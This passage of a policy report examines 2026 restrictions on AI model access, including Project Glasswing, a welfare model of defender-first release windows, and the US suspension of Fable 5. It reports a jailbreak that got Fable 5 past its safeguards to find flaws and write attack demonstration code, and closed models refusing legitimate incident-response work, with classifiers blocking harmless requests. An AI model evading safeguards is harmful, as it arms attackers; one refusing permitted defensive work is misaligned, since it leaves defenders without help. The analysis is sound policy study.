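The backlog then grew. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 37,966 reported findings with 217 marked as fixed. The comparison exaggerates the failure, because maintainers had not yet received most of the findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that 4,866 findings had reached maintainers and still awaited a fix. Maintainers had therefore fixed about 4% of the findings they had received. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program cURL, examined 34 of the 45 reports he received and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

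These figures leave out much of the benefit. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German article that checks the count, points out that outsiders can see only the open-source part of the project, not the flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly patch in their own products. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, more than the public record shows for everyone combined. The window therefore seems to have worked much better for organisations that repair their own code than for projects that rely on volunteers.

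Attackers may also use the time better than defenders. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* argues that attackers have stronger incentives to automate their work and face fewer barriers. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* (2026) reports that the median time to fully resolve a flaw that attackers are known to exploit has risen from 32 days to 43. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that focusing on keeping models from bad actors could also draw money and political attention away from patching.

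### A model of who waits

Commey's paper turns this dispute into a mathematical model. A developer has a model that would help both attackers and defenders, and a planner who cares about everyone's welfare compares four policies:

- Controlled access, with the weights kept private.
- A defender-first window, followed by public release of the weights.
- Safeguarded open weights, in which the developer publishes the weights at once with default protections such as refusals.
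- Minimally restricted open weights, in which the developer publishes the weights at once with almost no protections.

Three groups respond to the choice to release or withhold a model. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, will look for a substitute if they can't get the model. Opportunistic attackers do harm only when access is easy. Defenders are spread across many organisations, each of which knows its own systems.

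Commey assumes that under restriction the wait for a substitute follows an exponential distribution, so a group's chance of finding one in the next week is the same however long it has already waited. The distribution depends only on the annual rate, and the average wait is one divided by that rate. In the paper's baseline, sophisticated adversaries have a rate of 0.95 and wait a little over a year on average, while defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait about 17 months.

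The yearly rates at which separate routes produce a substitute add up. If an adversary trying only to steal the weights would succeed after four years on average (a rate of 0.25 per year), and a comparable foreign model would appear after two years on average (0.5 per year), the combined rate is 0.75 per year and the average wait is 16 months. Perfect security against theft would lengthen that wait to only two years, so protecting the weights does little to delay an adversary who can rely on a foreign release.

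Commey compares the groups by adding up the time each spends with the capability, giving less weight to later years. With a substitution rate λ and a discount rate ρ, a group under restriction gets a fraction λ/(λ+ρ) of the value of having access from the first day. At the baseline discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get 73% of that value and defenders get 67%. The fraction always rises with λ, so restriction gives adversaries an advantage over defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. The advantage is only relative, because restriction delays both groups.

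Commey calls the results elementary, but they identify what a developer would have to measure before claiming that restriction gains time. They can't show that adversaries do find substitutes faster, because the baseline rates are assumptions. Adversaries can steal weights or buy access through intermediaries, which most defenders won't do, but a defender with good engineers can legally download an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did in July. Commey found no measurements of how fast either group finds substitutes. AISI's lag isn't such a measurement, because a particular group may get a working substitute earlier through theft or later for lack of hardware.

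### Why faster adversaries are not enough to justify release

Release also helps people who would never have found a substitute, so the developer should not necessarily publish just because restriction favours adversaries.

At the baseline rates, about 61% of sophisticated adversaries and about 50% of defenders would have a substitute after a year of restriction. Publishing the weights on the first day would bring both figures to 100%, adding 39 points for adversaries and 50 for defenders. If the model were equally useful to both, release would add more to defence. But opportunistic attackers have almost no other route to the capability, so release would take them from close to 0% to 100%. Whether that outweighs the benefit to defenders depends on how many opportunistic attackers there are and how much harm each can do.

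The model may also be more useful to one group than to the other. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to them. Release then adds slightly more capability to the adversaries than to the defenders, even though the adversaries would have found a substitute sooner.

Default safeguards matter for the same reason. Commey assumes that sophisticated users remove them at once, but they can still deter casual attackers. In the baseline, they prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the model's benefit to defenders by 13% through friction, such as refusals of legitimate work.

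Published weights also can't be recalled, so Commey assigns the open policies a one-time loss. Controlled access can cause one-time losses too, for example if someone breaks into the provider's systems, a government takes over its decisions, or a single failure affects all its customers at once. The baseline sets the losses from controlled access to zero, which favours control, and the simulations then vary them.

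Commey also considers an adversary that already has an adequate substitute, which is close to the world Schneier describes. Restriction then does not affect that adversary's capability and may deprive defenders of a tool. Even so, release is better only if the yearly gain to defenders and other users, minus the yearly harm from extra casual misuse, exceeds the one-time cost multiplied by the discount rate. With the baseline values of 0.38 for that cost and 0.35 for the discount rate, the net gain must exceed about 0.13 a year in the model's welfare units. If there are enough casual attackers, restriction remains the better policy even when it has no effect on states.

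### What the simulations show

Commey then computed the best policy for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including the substitution rates, the amount of casual misuse and the cost of irreversible release. The exercise used three sets of input ranges, and the shares below are the proportion of combinations in which each policy was best.

| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Best in, with the main ranges | Best in, with wider ranges |
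|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These shares count combinations of assumptions and are not probabilities. They depend heavily on the ranges the analyst thinks plausible. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of cases with the narrowest ranges and in 32.3% with the widest, where it nearly ties with safeguarded open weights. Some margins are also very small. With the main ranges, the defender-first window was best in 642 cases, but by less than 0.01 in 118 of them.

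The level of casual misuse affects the results more than the speed at which adversaries find substitutes, although most of the public argument is about that speed. The share for controlled access falls from 25.3% in the slowest quarter of the range for substitution to 12.9% in the fastest, but it rises from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of the range for casual misuse to 38.2% in the highest. The benefits of openness also matter a lot. In the baseline, Commey assumes that safeguarded open weights bring more than four times the general benefit of controlled access, through privacy, competition and local control. The simulations change the size of that advantage but never the order of the three more open policies. Someone who doubted the advantage would find much more support for control in the same model.

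At the baseline, a defender-first window does slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. The best window lasts 1.72 years, but the program allowed no more than two years, and Commey warns against treating the figure as a recommendation.

### When a defender-first window succeeds

Selected defenders benefit from early access only once they have turned it into protection, for example by installing a patch. Commey treats the time they need as exponential as well. For a window to give them a real head start, they have to finish before sophisticated adversaries find a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone. The probability of this is

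[m/(m+s)] × [1 − exp(−(m+s)T)]

where m is the defenders' deployment rate, s is the adversaries' substitution rate and T is the length of the window, all measured in years. The first factor is the probability that defenders beat adversaries when there is no deadline. The second is the probability that one of them finishes before the window closes.

The paper's baseline sets m at 2.5, so defenders need a little under five months on average. With a one-year window, T is 1. The table applies the formula to the paper's value of s and to two shorter waits, seven and four months, which match the ends of AISI's range. The rows for these shorter waits are illustrations, not results from the paper.

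| Adversaries' average wait for a substitute | s | Probability of success, one-year window | Probability of success, unlimited window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 months (the paper's baseline) | 0.95 | 70% | 72% |
| 7 months | 1.71 | 58% | 59% |
| 4 months | 3 | 45% | 45% |

In the four-month row, for example, m + s is 5.5, so the first factor is 2.5/5.5, or about 0.455. The second factor is 1 − exp(−5.5), or about 0.996, and multiplying them gives 45%.

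Even with a wait of only four months, the typical deployment has a 45% chance of finishing in time. If many organisations work at the same speed, the planner should also expect 45% of them to be protected before adversaries arrive, so it is hard to call the wait futile. The formula counts an organisation that finishes a week after the window closes as a failure, although its protection still has value.

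The last column shows that a longer window would add almost nothing, since one side has nearly always finished by the end of a year. Faster deployment helps far more. If defenders doubled their deployment rate to 5, their chance against adversaries who wait four months would rise from 45% to 62%. But if they needed two years on average, as some volunteer projects might, their chance in a one-year window would fall to about 26% even against the baseline adversaries. Commey gives a still worse case, with a deployment rate of 0.5 and a substitution rate of 4. The defenders' chance is then 11%, and extending the window could not raise it above one in nine.

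These figures are somewhat pessimistic if the lag is predictable, because the exponential assumption allows a lucky adversary to find a substitute in the first week. If the substitute were instead an open-weight model that nobody had until its release exactly seven months later, defenders with the same deployment rate would have a 77% chance of finishing first. With a lag of exactly four months, they would have a 57% chance. In reality, some adversaries could steal weights early while others waited for an open release, so the true chances probably lie between these figures and the exponential ones.

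The formula also omits some risks. Selected defenders may leak the model or install a patch that doesn't work, and attackers may target organisations left out of the programme. A date alone can't show whether anyone has become safer. Commey therefore recommends ending a window when defenders reach concrete milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, and reviewing it whenever new foreign weights appear or costs fall sharply.

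### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, reached a similar position with a different argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that AI could help terrorists cause catastrophes, but she disagrees that governments must therefore indefinitely keep such AI from spreading. Her reason is that the cost of matching any given level of performance is falling. She writes that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster often becomes possible on a high-end gaming chip in only a couple of years.

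This leads Toner to separate two kinds of policy target. A frontier target covers whoever has the most advanced systems at the time, and governments can pursue it by watching the largest clusters. A fixed-capability target covers a particular ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox. As that ability becomes cheaper to develop, officials have to watch ever more people and machines, and their rules become more invasive and less effective. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear bomb kept shrinking, until the traces in anybody's garden were enough.

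The distinction shows that Schneier's list of futile controls is too broad. Export controls on chips can't stop someone from running a small model at home, but they may still limit how many countries can build the clusters that train frontier models. Toner therefore opposes chip controls as a defence against terrorists but thinks they are a much more realistic way to limit the number of countries with such clusters.

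To counter misuse, she proposes treating the lag as an "adaptation buffer", the time between learning what AI will soon let attackers do and attackers being able to do it. Society can use that time to become harder to attack. For cybersecurity, she suggests helping the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure rework their defences, and building the abilities of the newest models into widely used security products. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and investing in vaccines that work against many pathogens. She offers these measures as sketches, since she is an expert in neither field. Many of them don't involve AI, so the buffer is broader than Commey's window, where protection comes from giving defenders the model.

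Developers can lengthen a buffer by keeping new capabilities private for a while, which delays its end. Toner supports this. Better forecasting can also lengthen it by starting it earlier. If a company's tests show that its models are about to help novices make a known pathogen, preparation can begin before any model provides that help. Toner thought biology had already reached this point when she wrote.

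Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had made a related proposal a year earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected when a given capability has spread to a given extent. They present it as a complement to limits on diffusion, which become less practical as the number of developers grows.

Toner acknowledges that buffers may not prevent catastrophic attacks if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, or if infrastructure turns out to be very hard to secure. She also leaves out the danger that AI systems themselves escape human control, because people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of new tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

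### Resilience

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical of restriction than Toner. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that falling costs will keep adding new developers. Malicious actors can ignore a licensing rule, so enforcement would need unprecedented international coordination and increasingly draconian measures. They also think restriction creates a single point of failure. If a society relies on a few companies to restrict a capability, a leak of one model's weights could defeat the whole defence, and if many products depend on the same few models, one flaw can expose them all.

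They prefer resilience, a concept from earlier work on governing technology, which they define as a system's capacity to deal with harm through preparation as well as repair. They recommend early warning systems, help for defenders who want to adopt AI, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. They believe people with very different views of AI's future could agree on these measures. They also support releasing open models to promote competition, but accept that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one ever appeared, and advise caution.

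Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, directly addresses restrictions on hacking models. They estimate that nonproliferation can delay the spread of these capabilities by a few months at most. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict open-weight models and then even paid access to hosted ones, and they challenge supporters of restriction to specify where the restrictions should stop. Their main example of the alternative to restriction is automated tools for finding software flaws, such as fuzzers, which feed a program random inputs until it breaks. These tools have outperformed people for years and anybody can download them, yet defenders gained the most because they had better access to their own systems.

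Fuzzers are an encouraging example, but the Glasswing record suggests a limit. Fuzzers helped defenders who could fix the bugs the tools found, and the maintainers receiving thousands of AI-generated reports often can't fix what is reported. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk during the transition. Aspen Digital points out that giving such organisations a powerful model won't help if nobody there can judge its output. It wants the government's cybersecurity agency to supply training and methods for checking results along with the tools.

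The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a short delay, such as testing a model before release, can help defenders if it is done well, and Toner doesn't want the delay to become permanent. They differ from Schneier mainly in believing that governments could use the time. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. They think American government has become bad at all of these, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a handful of companies, and that this is a large part of why restriction is so tempting.

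## Case reports: restrictions imposed on AI models in 2026

Weeks after Kapoor and Narayanan published that warning, the US government made two of the world's most capable AI models unavailable everywhere by sending one company a letter. This was the most drastic of several restrictions in 2026, most of which arose from fear that AI would make hacking easier. Developers adopted some voluntarily. Governments ordered or requested others, and the White House denies having made any decision about restricting one OpenAI model.

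### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners on 7 April, it reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

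Anthropic itself decided to restrict access to the model, and kept officials informed. Its partners in the programme included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and it offered participants up to $100 million in free use. The public had never had the model, so nobody lost access, but all defenders outside the programme had to use weaker models.

On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, including operators of power, water and healthcare systems. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was moving quickly because it expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and some might release them without safeguards. It added that, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built safeguards good enough to offer such abilities to everyone.

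A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 ran on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which a few Glasswing partners received that day with fewer safeguards. Anthropic says it doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch, so it may have solved the problem in time, but skeptics had reason to ask what had changed in a week.

The defender-first window lasted nine weeks if Fable 5 counts as general release, but it is still open if it concerns only the hacking abilities, which Anthropic intended the safeguards to block. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the later Mythos 5.1 as limited to vetted organisations. In October the company opened three tiers of access to its most capable models, for which security professionals can apply.

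### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement with AI developers. Under this arrangement, a developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model", give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The director of the NSA would decide which models counted, using a classified test of hacking ability.

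Under one clause, nothing in that section of the order authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing AI models. This stops agencies from treating the order as a source of licensing power, but another clause preserves whatever powers they already hold under statute. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later. The Center for American Progress sees a stark contradiction between the first clause and the department's action, but the clause is narrower than that suggests.

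### Five hours on 12 June

The dispute began on the evening of Thursday 11 June, when Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a jailbreak its researchers had found. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, Fable 5. According to a source at Anthropic, they gave the company a 90-minute deadline at 1 p.m. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to the model by about 10 p.m.

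Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign national, wherever they lived, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This included citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The letter did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company's older models stayed available.

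### The government's reasons and the protest

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials gave Axios a broader reason, saying that no other model had reached the level of Mythos and that the government wanted its own systems hardened before any model at that level was released. They also accused Anthropic of not taking the jailbreak seriously. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that Amodei had refused the administration's requests and that the administration had imposed the controls reluctantly, Fortune (2026) reported.

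The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Anthropic itself had kept Mythos from the public for fear of misuse, and officials who hear on a Thursday night that its safeguards have a flaw may not want to wait for a full investigation. Switching off a hosted model can also be reversed, unlike a theft of data.

But the hole seems to have been small. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. It had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security researcher, who agreed that the prompts were ones an ordinary defender would use. Alex Stamos,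 Facebook's former security chief, spoke with technical staff involved in the dispute and told Axios that the findings did not look unique to Anthropic's models.

Stamos organised an open letter against the restrictions. More than 80 security experts had signed by Sunday 14 June, and nearly 150 by Tuesday, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that the government had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", as quoted in The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. They also feared that developers would remove useful abilities to avoid the same treatment. Moussouris said no fix could close the hole without making the model less useful to defenders.

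Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House then asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the restriction and the criteria for lifting it, in a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published on 18 June. They also asked whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities. They were right to ask, because if so, the restriction had taken a tool from Anthropic's customers while everyone else could still do the same things with other models.

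At a July hearing, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, testified that the decision rested on an evaluation of risk and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing body. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the later safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers rated the safeguards more highly than the officials who made the decision did.

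### Whether using a model is an export

Kessler's bureau used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. He testified that, unlike ordinary licensing, such a letter doesn't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. The legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before.

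It is doubtful that the power covers a hosted model. American rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone using Fable sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights or the source code. The export bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release.

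The Commerce Department's best reply is probably that access to a model resembles a transfer of the technology because users can distil it, and Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories distil its models. But the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though skilled people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It would be odd to treat distillation, a laborious way of copying a model, more strictly.

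The letter was also too broad for its stated purpose, since it cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries but applied to every foreign national in the world. Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later, so the courts may never decide whether they were lawful. The threat of similar controls remains useful to the government. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process.

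### How the controls ended

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies were on the list, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The remaining controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

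Even then, not everyone who had been due to receive Mythos 5 had access. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. The government still had a part in choosing the users, although the legal requirement had ended.

In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests. The classifier stopped Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming, which supports Moussouris's warning. The company also promised officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, technical staff to work alongside government testers, and a share of its computing power. Bove notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and could hardly do so under the threat of another shutdown. The planned share sale may explain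 the concessions better than the jailbreak does.

The administration had already clashed with Anthropic earlier in the year, when the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection. The hurried letter could reflect either retaliation or alarm, and the public evidence doesn't show which.

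### The GPT-5.6 preview

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked it to limit the first release to a small group of partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to do this ahead of a launch. OpenAI agreed and opened a preview on 26 June.

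OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) describe a stricter arrangement than this suggests, in which OpenAI submitted names, officials gave feedback and customers needed clearance. OpenAI said the arrangement should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from defenders, businesses and partners abroad.

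OpenAI had found that Sol, the strongest version, could identify flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. Sol also had extensive safeguards. OpenAI seems to have accepted the delay as the quickest way to a full launch. The request came two weeks after the Anthropic letter, which makes it hard to see as purely optional. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Altman said the company had made many changes during the talks, according to Fortune (2026).

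OpenAI announced on 7 July that it would release GPT-5.6 to the public two days later, after a 13-day delay. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given a "green light". A White House official denied this and said that companies alone decide when to release their models. If that is true, there is no official decision to challenge. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the emerging system a "backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, complained that it had no consistent rules.

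### Hugging Face and GLM-5.2

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. When closed models refused to help analyse the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model.

The refusals are a predictable result of how developers build safeguards. Anthropic says it sets its classifiers to block ambiguous security requests, along with some that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Someone investigating an attack has to ask about attack code, and those questions can look much like an attacker's. Anthropic's October tiers block fewer requests from verified professionals, but a victim who hasn't already applied may not have time to do so during an attack.

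In this incident, a substitute model, GLM-5.2, helped a defender. A ban on Chinese open-weight models would have left Hugging Face with one fewer option when it needed help. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, or whether GLM-5.2 did the work as well as a closed model would have.

### The August framework and Chinese open weights

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August and presented it to AI companies at the White House on 4 August, but didn't publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that companies that weren't invited still didn't know what it contained. Smaller developers complained. According to Fortune (2026), the public and much of the industry didn't know, among other things, which models the framework covers, what its thresholds are or how trusted partners are chosen.

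Sources told Axios that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art" (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). The Center for American Progress worries about how a president could use such secrecy. For instance, one party's national committee could become a trusted partner before an election while the other did not. This is hypothetical, but no published rule would prevent it.

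The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written before officials finished the framework, identified weaknesses in any voluntary scheme. Developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Government computers holding sensitive details of many models would also attract spies.

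The framework excludes all open-weight models, including the strongest Chinese ones, although developers can't withdraw these after release as they can closed models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains that the framework depends on companies wanting the government's favor, which Chinese developers don't need. Testing a model whose weights are already public also gives officials nothing to withhold. This reasoning is weaker for American open-weight models, which officials could test before release.

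Officials have also considered direct curbs on open-weight models, and the industry is split over them. Amodei wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models, and the exemption of Chinese open-weight models from US tests was a setback for him, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has echoed Amodei's claim that Chinese models break American rules. Meanwhile, 25 companies and institutions, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face, signed a letter opposing early restrictions. Google, xAI and Anthropic did not sign, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026). Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic competes with those models.

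The debate has since moved towards who may buy Chinese models. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). A purchasing rule like this is much easier to enforce than a ban on downloads, because the government can check its own contractors.

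### China's own restrictions

Chinese officials have also discussed curbing overseas access to the country's models, and on 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover installing a restricted model abroad but not using one through a website, app or API. The American directive in June, by contrast, cut off remote use.

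The draft exempts technology that developers have already published, and open-source exports would face a simpler licensing process. It would therefore have little effect on the existing Chinese open-weight models that worry American officials. Nobody has lost access to a model because of the draft so far, but exporters already have to register in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). If China did restrict future open releases, it would limit foreign access to its models more effectively than anything Washington has tried, because the restriction would apply before publication.

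### The withheld cryptographic findings

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each company's unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet during testing (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 2026). The companies told the US government first. They restricted access to the findings and didn't name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. Both said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

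Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the Americans, judged the discovery new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, but the companies' statement did not announce a pause. As far as the public record shows, the companies are keeping the findings secret by choice, not under a legal order.

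The case for secrecy is stronger here than for Mythos. Organisations can move to the newer standards without knowing exactly what is wrong with the old ones, so withholding the details harms defenders relatively little. But two companies reached such results separately, which suggests that a third could as well, and rivals also learn from the announcement that there is something to find. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that nobody should assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She supports careful disclosure and opposes slowing the research.

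### Costs, and harms that may not have happened

| Restriction | Who decided, and on what authority | Who went without | Duration and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | Anthropic, by its own choice | Everyone outside its partner list | Nine weeks until Fable 5; versions with fewer safeguards still require vetting |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Commerce Secretary, under export law | All users | Nearly three weeks for Fable 5; ended after a new classifier and promises to officials |
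| GPT-5.6, 26 June | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Everyone outside the preview | 13 days; ended after tests and talks |
| August framework | White House, under a voluntary order | Nobody directly; the government may see models up to 30 days before other partners | In force |
| China's draft list, 16 October | Commerce ministry | Nobody yet; exporters must register | Awaiting a final list |
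| Cryptographic findings, 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own choice | Everyone they have not briefed | Continuing |

In the Fable case, a government got a hosted model shut down worldwide less than five hours after issuing a directive. This was possible so quickly because a single American company held the weights and obeyed the law, and no official could have done the same to Kimi K2.7.

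The suspension also hurt customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to find every internal tool that called the two models, even indirectly, and to work out which foreign employees could reach them. Firms that had built Fable 5 into their products faced interruptions even if all their staff were American. Switching to another model could mean new security checks and a review of promises to clients. Allied governments and businesses also learned that Washington could cut them off without notice. There is no reliable estimate of the financial cost, and Fable 5's return didn't undo all of the harm, since its classifier still blocks more ordinary work.

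The benefits are harder to find. Anthropic said in June that it knew of no jailbreak of Fable 5 that had led to harm. When Congress questioned Kessler in July, he defended the decision by citing a risk assessment but did not point to any attack the decision had stopped. The absence of an attack during those weeks proves little, because it could mean either that the controls blocked a serious attacker or that nobody was planning an attack.

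Some evidence would narrow the question. Anthropic required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so it could study misuse. A search of those records could show whether anyone tried to use the model for attacks between 9 and 12 June, but not what people would have done in the following weeks. The government could also publish its evaluation, at least in summary, so that outsiders could compare the abilities that caused concern with those of models that stayed on sale.

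The clearest recorded case of prevented harm came from using a restricted model. Anthropic reported in its May update that Mythos Preview had helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. A bank outside the programme would have had to catch the fraud without the model.

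## Comparative tests: how far open-weight models trail closed ones

Much of the dispute over Fable 5 was about whether other models could do the same things. Testers can check this by giving several models the same tasks. The results also show the capability lag between closed and open-weight models, and so roughly how long a restriction on closed models can last before anyone can download a comparable one.

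### How to compute a lag

To compute a lag, a tester needs a way to score models and a rule for when one has caught up with another. The scores usually come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, or from an index that combines many benchmarks.

The rule used to measure the lag can change the estimate a lot. Suppose a closed model released on 1 January scores 60, another released on 1 April scores 70, and an open-weight model released on 1 June scores 65. One tester could put the open-weight model two months behind, because closed models first exceeded 65 on 1 April. Another could put it five months behind, because the best closed model it has beaten came out on 1 January. The two estimates differ more when closed models improve in large jumps than when they improve in small steps.

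A lag is the age of the closed models that open-weight ones have now matched, so it is also a poor guide to how long today's best closed model will stay ahead if that model is an unusually large advance. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so measuring it on release days gives a shorter figure than averaging it over time.

### General ability

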